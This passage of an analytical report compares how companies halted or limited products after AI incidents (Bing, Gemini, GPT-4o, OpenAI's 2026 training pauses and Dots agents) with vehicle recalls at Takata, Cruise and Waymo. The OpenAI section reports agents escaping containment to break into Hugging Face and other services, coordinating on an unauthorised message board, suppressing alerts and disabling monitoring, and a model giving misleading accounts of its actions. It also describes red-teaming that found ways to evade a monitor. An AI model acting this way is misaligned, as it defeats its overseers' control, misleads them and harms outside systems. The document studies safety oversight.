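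If the Kumma affair did influence Mattel, it was the only one of the four incidents to delay a launch in a new product, and the delay came from the customer. In a letter to both companies dated January 29, 2026, a California state senator described his bill for a four-year ban on selling and developing toys with built-in chatbots (California State Senate, 2026). On March 12, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing such toys unfairly (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

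### How well each halt matched the fault

A halt can miss part of the fault, or stop many things that work. Both happened in these cases.

| Incident | Where the fault probably was | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | The model's handling of long conversations and of tone | Conversations of more than five turns | About six weeks, in stages |
| Gemini | The tuning of the app's image feature | All pictures of people in the app | About six months |
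| GPT-4o | The weights of one new version | That version | No return date |
| Kumma | The toy's safeguards, the model or both | OpenAI's service to one toymaker, and all that toymaker's sales | Sales: about ten days. OpenAI's service: unclear |

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was the closest match. The fault had come with one update, and OpenAI still had the previous week's version, so it could remove the faulty weights without shutting down ChatGPT. It also had little reason to stop products that had never used the update. But OpenAI had been worried about flattery in GPT-4o before April, and the earlier version was less sycophantic, not free of the problem. The weakness in its launch tests also remained until it changed them, and those tests may have covered other products too.

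Google's halt covered far more than the requests that had failed, since most requests for pictures of people had nothing to do with Vikings or Nazis. But it is hard to build software that identifies requests with a historical setting, and a filter for them would have made mistakes. People could also do without the pictures, or get them elsewhere. A broad halt was sensible for the first weeks. Six months is harder to judge without knowing what Google tested, but returning early with the same fault would have hurt the company more than returning late.

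Microsoft's cap of five questions per conversation addressed the first cause it had found, because it prevented the long conversations in which the model became confused. It did less about the second, because a rude message can set the tone in the first turn. The phone apps added little risk as long as the cap applied there too. Microsoft should have delayed the Skype launch until it had tested the chatbot in group conversations, with one person trying to provoke it. A week or two would probably have been enough.

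The response to Kumma was both too broad and too narrow. FoloToy cautiously stopped selling even the toys PIRG had not tested, but resumed sales before anyone outside the company had checked the fix. OpenAI cut off only the toymaker in the news, although any other toy running on its models could have had the same weakness. OpenAI could have required every developer of a children's toy to test its product with PIRG's conversations, including the long ones, and paused service to those that failed or did not reply. That would have inconvenienced some careful companies for a few days, but it would also have forced OpenAI to find out which of its customers were making toys.

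## OpenAI, July to December 2026: training paused, a model shelved, a new agent launched

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused work on its strongest models and cancelled the release of another, but kept launching products. On September 29, during the second pause, it introduced Dots, personal agents that carry out tasks for their users without waiting for each request. An agent is an AI model connected to software, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions.

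In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o that the public was already using. The failures that led to the pauses of 2026 happened inside the company, in models that customers could not use, so OpenAI had to decide how much a failure in research should count against a product built on a related model.

### Halts and launches from July to December

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. KQED explained that the agents had orders to hack, but not to "leave the building". Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also broke into four other services.

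| Date in 2026 | Incident or halt | Launch | Model involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the break-in | – | An unreleased model, not Astra |
| August 7 | OpenAI slows work on Astra because of its hacking ability | – | GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | – | Its latest models meant for release |
| Early September | – | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
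| September 20 | An agent in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI stops that run | – | An internal research model |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces a wider pause | – | Its most capable models |
| September 28 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved a model | – | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 29 | – | Dots, for Pro subscribers | GPT-6 Astra |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training | – | Its most capable models |
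| Mid-November | – | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| December 2 | – | Dots, for $20 subscribers | Unclear |

Astra is OpenAI's flagship line, and Sol is a cheaper one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased model carried out the July break-in. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, so they did not run on the model that broke into Hugging Face or on the one that OpenAI shelved, although all three OpenAI models probably had similar training.

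OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, to do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its permissions and whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

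Unlike with GPT-4o, the tests stopped the launch before any customer used the model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later, and on November 17 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models.

### What OpenAI stopped, and what it required before restarting

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer.

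OpenAI had another reason besides the break-in. The company conceded in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if no release is planned. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

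OpenAI paused training a second time after a smaller incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But the company's kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

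OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

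| What OpenAI stopped | What it required before restarting | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Research work with code or internet tools | A review of each kind of work, and stronger isolation where needed | In stages. Much of the work on Astra was still on hold on August 18 |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Safer research computers and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
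| The largest planned training run | Smaller trials, tested safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour | August 28 |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Proof that the network gap was closed, and further attempts to break the system | October 1 |
| The run in which the agent got out | – | Never. OpenAI plans a new run instead |

These conditions were more specific than most promises companies made after earlier incidents. An engineer can check whether a network gap is closed, but "more evidence of good behaviour" is much vaguer, because OpenAI gave no pass mark and judged for itself when it had enough. Under its framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

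OpenAI's decision to start a new training run suggests that it saw a fault in the model as well as the network, since it could otherwise have closed the network gap and continued the old run. Training already penalised attempts to escape, according to 北京商报, and OpenAI planned to add further measures to the new run to keep the model on task.

Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any training run of this kind. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that by November OpenAI was training its frontier models without an internet connection and had a system that could stop a research job's output within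 35 seconds of an order.

### Why the products kept running

Both pauses covered research only. Work on customer products continued in August, and ChatGPT and the API ran as usual in September. OpenAI's main reason for exempting its products was that they had safeguards its research lacked. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had tested the safeguards its products used in July and believed they would have prevented the break-in.

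That is plausible, because OpenAI had supervised some of its research much less closely. Until August, it did not monitor all the research in which models used tools. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Automated detectors now inspect each word or fragment that a model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful reviewers. OpenAI estimated that the monitored work needed about 20% more computing power as a result. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they must pause the work.

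OpenAI also had evidence that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the kind of test that had led to the break-in and added tempting targets in the surrounding security system. A model failed if it attacked one of these targets instead of doing its task. Sol, without the safeguards used in products, attacked the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, software refused Astra permission for an action, and Astra did not try to get around the refusal.

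In an earlier, less public episode, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, the same model that disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. The company concluded that tests never perfectly match real use, so developers also need to release models gradually and watch them.

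This is a good argument for letting a few people try a new agent under close supervision, but it supports a wide launch only if the company has learned something from the small trial. It also suggests that agents such as Dots need separate tests, because they too work for long periods and may develop faults that never appear in a short conversation.

### The checks on Dots

At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month, could get Dots on a personal account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agents needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company and its users learn how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In November, OpenAI tested Dots with some subscribers to the $20 Plus tier (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*). On December 2, it opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and,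 on several plans, to people in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

A Dot can watch for an increase in its user's internet bill and look for a better deal. If a shop cuts the price of a television the user has just bought, the Dot can ask for a refund of the difference if the user approves (OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Users must also approve purchases. In the United States, these go through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

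In every product built on Astra-class models, software also checks the model's reasoning and actions, and stops those that look unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks by agents (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Approval works well for a purchase, because the user can see the item and the price. It works less well when the user doesn't understand the action, or has already approved ten harmless ones in a row and probably won't read the eleventh request carefully. The user could also approve something quite different from what a Dot was about to do if the Dot described it misleadingly. Giving misleading accounts of this kind was one of the weaknesses that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would have been especially serious in Dots.

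OpenAI is also expanding what Dots can do, including for people who already have one. Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords, Ortiz reported, and OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses. If an agent emails a private document to a stranger, nobody can recall it, whereas a user can usually recover the money spent on a wrong purchase.

### Critics, METR and California's lawsuit

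Early critics focused mostly on how little OpenAI had noticed. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that watching agents' records closely was "101 of agent monitoring". The attack lasted days, and OpenAI discovered it only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

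In August, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had used a message board without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. The break-in therefore looks more like an extreme case of pursuing a goal without regard for the rules than like malice. This is still a concern for a personal agent, because it pursues a goal in every task.

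In October METR published a second investigation, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that no one was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when their work began. OpenAI had written in August that its earlier monitoring had focused partly on such runs. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different dates or runs. The rules OpenAI announced in August require it to monitor these runs whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol.

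A coalition of state attorneys general went further, arguing that OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe threatened their states with substantial harm, according to the Iowa Attorney General. In August Alabama demanded documents over what it called a complete lack of oversight (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). The coalition inferred too much from the break-in, which showed that OpenAI had failed to control its own tests but not whether ChatGPT's different safeguards were adequate.

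California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls this a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Under this theory, a company can be liable for how it develops a model even if no product fails.

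The part of the complaint most relevant to Dots concerns monitoring. Bonta points out that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI relies largely on monitoring and similar safeguards to justify keeping its products running.

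OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, stronger safeguards, and a new system for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He is right that others have had similar trouble. Anthropic, which delayed its next big training run in November, reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests during the summer and disclosed three in which its models had got out, 北京商报 reported. But an industry-wide problem is a reason for every company to be careful about launching agents, and Pusateri's comparison does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

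### From a failed test to a consumer agent

Much of what went wrong in July and September could not recur in the same form in Dots. The agents in July had instructions to attack computer systems, which few people will give a personal assistant. Both incidents depended on weaknesses in research networks, where Dots do not run. But Dots browse the internet as part of their normal operation, so they don't need to break out of anything to reach it, and isolation can't protect the public from them. Their safety depends on the model staying within its task, the user's approval and the monitor.

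A less dramatic set of incidents is a better guide. Condon reported that in the summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond what people had asked of them while searching US government websites. In one case they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. No secrets got out, but searching websites is the kind of task people give a Dot, and the same lapse with a user's medical or bank records would be serious.

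GPT-6 Astra's clean results are evidence that it is less prone to this, but by the rule of three, even 1,000 clean tests would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. OpenAI also designed some of these tests around the July attack, so they are better at detecting a repeat of it than a different failure, such as forwarding an email to the wrong person.

The monitor should catch some of what remains, but how much it helps depends on whether it can fail at the same time as the model. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent tries to exceed its instructions in 1% of difficult tasks and the monitor stops 95% of those attempts. Then 0.05% of difficult tasks go wrong, or one in 2,000. If the agent also evades the monitor in a fifth of its attempts, the share rises to 1% × (20% + 80% × 5%), or 0.24%, nearly five times as high. Even if the monitor stopped 99% of the other attempts, the share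 would still be about 0.21%. The reports of agents that avoided or disabled monitoring therefore matter more for Dots than the break-in does.

OpenAI was right to leave ChatGPT running during both pauses. Its users did not have the faulty models, and switching it off would have disrupted hundreds of millions of people for little gain in safety. The decision to launch Dots on September 29 is harder to judge. The first users were few, and the model had done well in the most relevant tests. But OpenAI had learned only nine days earlier that an important assumption in one of its safety cases was false, and it had not finished testing the fix. It should have waited a week or two, long enough to find out whether the monitor and the means of stopping a Dot had any of the same faults as those used in its research. A short delay would not have harmed subscribers, who had managed without Dots until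 then.

By December the company had nine weeks of real use to go on, which was better evidence than research incidents. It could count how often the monitor had stopped a Dot, how often those stops were correct, and how many users had complained of actions they never approved. It could also have planted opportunities for a Dot to overstep in test accounts, such as a stored password that the task did not require, and recorded how often a Dot used them and how often the monitor detected it. OpenAI told Ortiz it was widening the launch because its models had become more efficient, which shows that the company could afford the launch but not that Dots were safe enough.

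A partial halt would have been reasonable. OpenAI could have given Plus subscribers Dots that search, compare and draft, and held back stored passwords and email addresses until those figures were good. It should also repeat the tests whenever it moves Dots to a new model, including GPT-6.2 Astra, because GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the version it was meant to replace.

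## Road vehicles: Takata airbags, Cruise and Waymo

OpenAI set its own restart conditions in 2026 and decided itself when it had met them. Carmakers have less freedom, because a 1966 US law governs how they handle a dangerous fault in vehicles they have already sold. Takata supplied one kind of airbag part to 19 carmakers. Cruise and Waymo each used one driving system for their driverless taxis in several cities. Cruise stopped everywhere after a single crash, while Waymo kept opening in new cities during a series of recalls.

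### What US recall law requires

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act covers defects in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials that create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The act does not specify how many failures make a defect. In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, including misuse the maker could have foreseen. The government does not have to show why the parts fail, so a carmaker cannot delay a recall by saying it is still looking for the cause.

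The manufacturer of a vehicle or part must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself. The manufacturer must then notify owners and repair the vehicle free of charge, replace it, or refund the price minus depreciation. Software faults are usually repaired with an update.

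Owners may generally keep driving recalled vehicles while they wait for repairs, but dealers may not deliver new ones. In a letter to Waymo about a 2025 recall, NHTSA explained that once a manufacturer has reported a safety defect, it may not sell, import or deliver the affected vehicles until it has repaired them. Rental companies with more than 35 cars may not rent out unrepaired ones either, though federal law lets dealers sell used cars with open recalls. Applied to an AI assistant, the rule for new cars would fully halt its launch in new products until the defect was fixed.

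The ban fits a robotaxi company poorly. Waymo sells rides in cars it owns, so it can open a service in another city without selling a car. The ban also has no effect if the company repairs the software before it reports the defect.

### Takata: one part in 19 makers' cars

Takata's inflators, the metal canisters that fill airbags with gas, contained ammonium nitrate, a cheap compound that absorbs moisture. After years of humidity and changing temperatures, the compound can break down and burn too fast, which bursts the canister and throws metal fragments at the driver or passenger. By 2025, NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, and carmakers had recalled about 67 million inflators there.

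The first recall, by Honda in November 2008, covered about 4,000 cars. Takata blamed factory mistakes, such as a press that had packed the propellant badly, so the early recalls covered only inflators from the suspect production lines. But inflators outside the recalls kept bursting. In 2016, after three technical investigations, NHTSA concluded that the inflators burst because their propellant had been exposed to moisture and heat for a long time, and it extended the recalls to every front inflator of this type without a drying agent. A factory mistake had been the cheaper explanation for Takata, which later pleaded guilty to fraud over false test reports. xAI gave a similarly narrow explanation when it blamed three stray lines of instructions. The Takata case is a reason to test such an explanation on the products it implies are safe.

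Suppliers could not make tens of millions of replacements at once, so NHTSA scheduled repairs by risk. An expert working for the agency estimated that inflators became dangerous after six to nine years in the hottest and most humid states, ten to fifteen in a middle zone, and fifteen to twenty in the coolest. NHTSA therefore put older cars in places like Florida first and staggered the later recalls up to December 2019. Some owners received a new inflator of the same faulty design as a stopgap, because it would be safe for years. In some Hondas from 2001 to 2003, up to half the inflators burst in tests, and NHTSA told owners to drive those cars only to a dealer for repair.

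Inflators with a drying agent contained the same propellant as the recalled ones, but NHTSA did not recall them all. It gave Takata until the end of 2019 to prove that they were safe. In 2017 Takata recalled 2.7 million that used one type of drying agent, after tests showed that their propellant was also breaking down. In 2020 the agency decided that the evidence did not yet justify recalling the rest, and in 2021 it opened an investigation into about 30 million vehicles that contained them. The drying agent was like a filter that protects one AI product from a fault in a model it shares with others. NHTSA accepted it as a reason to delay a wider recall, and kept checking whether it still worked.

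General Motors argued that its large trucks did not need the repair because their inflators had a different design and their cabs stayed cooler. It cited tens of thousands of airbag deployments in those trucks without a rupture. That was better evidence than most companies can offer, but the inflators in those deployments were mostly younger than the ones still in the trucks would be in a few years. NHTSA rejected the argument in November 2020, after GM had spent four years seeking an exemption while owners went without a repair. GM then agreed to recall nearly six million trucks.

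Because the recalls were staged, it was still legal to sell new cars that were due for recall later. In 2016, four carmakers told a US Senate committee that some of their new cars had Takata inflators that would come under recall by the end of 2018.

### Cruise: a national halt after one crash

In October 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Houston. Just two months earlier, California had allowed it to start charging for rides at any hour in San Francisco.

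On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

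Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said it had seen video only up to the first stop, and had learned of the dragging from another agency ten days after the meeting. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Cruise had planned to play the video without comment, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody pointed out what the officials might have missed. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

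On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order applied only in California, but two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city, and in November it also stopped those with a human at the wheel.

Cruise had good reason to stop everywhere at first, because its cars ran the same software and one in Houston would have reacted to the same crash in the same way. It recalled 950 vehicles on November 7 and prepared an update that would keep a car still after such a collision. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 10 million miles a year would then have one every one to ten years. Cruise's cars had driven only about five million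 miles in total without a driver, so a clean record up to October could not have ruled out the fault.

The update did not return Cruise's driverless taxis to service. The chief executive resigned in November, and in December Cruise dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. It returned to a few cities in 2024 with human drivers on board. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports, and in November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business on December 10, 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited cost and competition, so the crash was not the only cause. But Cruise needed years of investment, and it had lost more than a year of driverless service and the trust of the officials who could allow that service to resume.

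### Waymo's eight recalls

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Between February 2024 and November 2026 it filed eight recalls of its driving software.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a truck under tow | Done before filing |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Done before filing |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates across the road | Done before filing |
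| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Done before filing, but NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drove, with a final repair to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Finished on June 29 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | Cars kept off freeways, with a final repair to follow |
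| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police directing traffic | Done before filing |

Five of the eight recalls recorded repairs that Waymo had already made. As Hogan wrote in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, "The taxis aren't going anywhere". Each recall covered all or nearly all of Waymo's driverless cars at the time, so the vehicle numbers mostly follow the growth of the fleet and are a poor measure of how dangerous each fault was.

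Waymo's first recall followed a small common-cause failure. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), one of its cars in Phoenix struck a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo struck the same pickup. Neither crash hurt anyone. If one car fails in an unusual situation, the chance that another car with the same software will fail in the same situation is close to 100%.

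The next two faults were just as specific. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the car that hit a pole in a Phoenix alley had assigned the pole a low "damage score", and its map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. Waymo changed both the software and the map. The second fault, which involved chains and gates, took longer to fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and listed seven collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more. Every car had the repair by December 26, 2024, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), but the company did not decide to call it a recall until May 2025.

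### School buses: a repair that did not hold

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting other road users' movements, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way. *Waymo's Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084 (2025)* dates the first known case to September 22 and lists 12 traffic citations by November 14.

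NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after the media reported that a Waymo car had come out of a side street and turned around the front of a school bus as students were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo decided on October 30 to send out a special update and finished installing it on November 17. It believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving until it could ensure its cars would obey the law.

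At 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. The car then prompted a human remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

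That failure had a different immediate cause from the ones in September, because the software had flagged the need for a check and a person had given the wrong answer. An update aimed only at the software's tendency to make way for the bus could not have prevented it. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

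### New cities and closed freeways in 2026

Waymo's launches in 2026 ran alongside repeated trouble on freeways, where it took its cars off the road and put them back.

| Date in 2026 | Fault or restriction | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| February | – | Dallas, for people on a waiting list |
| April | Flood limits on all cars, and freeway limits after six entries into construction zones in Phoenix | – |
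| May 19 | Freeway limits again, after seven entries near San Francisco | – |
| June 25 | Cars begin to return to freeways | – |
| August 4 | – | Dallas, for everyone |
| August 19 | – | A new van, the Ojai, for all riders in three cities |
| September 2 | – | Denver, San Diego and Tampa, for some riders |
| October 14 | – | San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, for everyone |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways | – |
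| By November 17 | Waymo leaves freeways in every city | – |

In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a freeway ramp. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of planned closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Better information about planned closures could not by itself have fixed the weighting problem. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, changed the software, and began to return to freeways on June 25. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29.

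The new repair also failed. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9, according to the recall documents described in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's DMV concluded that the company's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

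As with Cruise, the order covered only California and the company extended it nationwide. But Waymo kept offering rides on city streets and stopped only freeway driving, which had been available in the San Francisco area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By then the company was operating in 15 cities, up from 14 in September, though Aguilar Prieto counts 13 areas. It introduces each one in steps, including trials on closed courses and tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). As of November 30, Waymo had not finished the freeway repair.

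Those steps can reveal that a local road confuses the cars, but they are less likely to reveal a rare fault that the cars already have everywhere. Denver, for example, has school buses just as Austin does. The flood recall raised a similar question about Tampa, where summer storms often leave water on the roads. In May, Waymo was still developing a final repair and relying on limits tied to weather and maps, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA told the company to file a description of the final repair. Before opening in Tampa in September, Waymo needed either that repair or evidence that the limits worked there too. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up in the new cities, which shows demand but not whether the service was ready.

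### Why Cruise stopped everywhere and Waymo did not

The companies' openness with regulators explains much of the difference. California suspended Cruise partly because officials believed it had hidden the worst part of the crash, which left them little reason to trust what it said about the rest of the system. Waymo discussed the two tow-truck collisions with NHTSA four days after they happened. On January 23, 2026, one of its cars struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day. Prompt reporting lets a regulator judge how far a fault extends, which makes a partial halt possible.

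Severity mattered too. The Cruise car badly injured someone by driving on after a crash, whereas Waymo reported no injuries from the incidents involving chains, school buses or closed lanes. The lack of injuries may be partly luck. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as about one in four. The three entries on November 9 may also have shared one cause, which would make the evidence weaker. California was right to act without waiting for a car to hit a construction worker.

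Waymo could also point to its overall record. Rivers reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, Waymo would have five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Even a fault that caused ten more would leave it far below the human total, so taking every Waymo off the road could do more harm than good if its passengers switched to ordinary cars. An AI assistant rarely has such a clear comparison, because people who lose access to it may look something up, ask a friend or do nothing.

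But an average over all driving is weak evidence of how safe the cars are around school buses or freeway construction, and the children and road workers who face those risks did not choose to ride in a Waymo. The record supports keeping the cars on ordinary streets, but not sending them back into the situations in which they keep failing.

The speed of updates explains only part of these outcomes. Cruise had a repair ready about five weeks after its crash. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school-bus incident to finish its update, and incidents continued for much of the next year. Fast updates also spread faults quickly, as the August 2025 release did. Controlling its software let Waymo withdraw from freeways, or from roads likely to flood, while the rest of the service ran. Within days, Cruise could have made its cars stay still after any collision, but by late October it had to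 convince regulators that the dragging was the only thing it had left out of its account.

Waymo was therefore right not to stop everywhere, and the scale of its freeway withdrawal in November was about right. It handled school buses less well. The halt that Austin's schools requested would have suspended service on some streets for a few hours each school day, and Waymo should have applied it in every city after the January incident. It could still have opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, while keeping its cars away from schools during those hours until it had gone a full term without a violation in the cities it already served.

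## Boeing 737 MAX: a late grounding and a cap on growth

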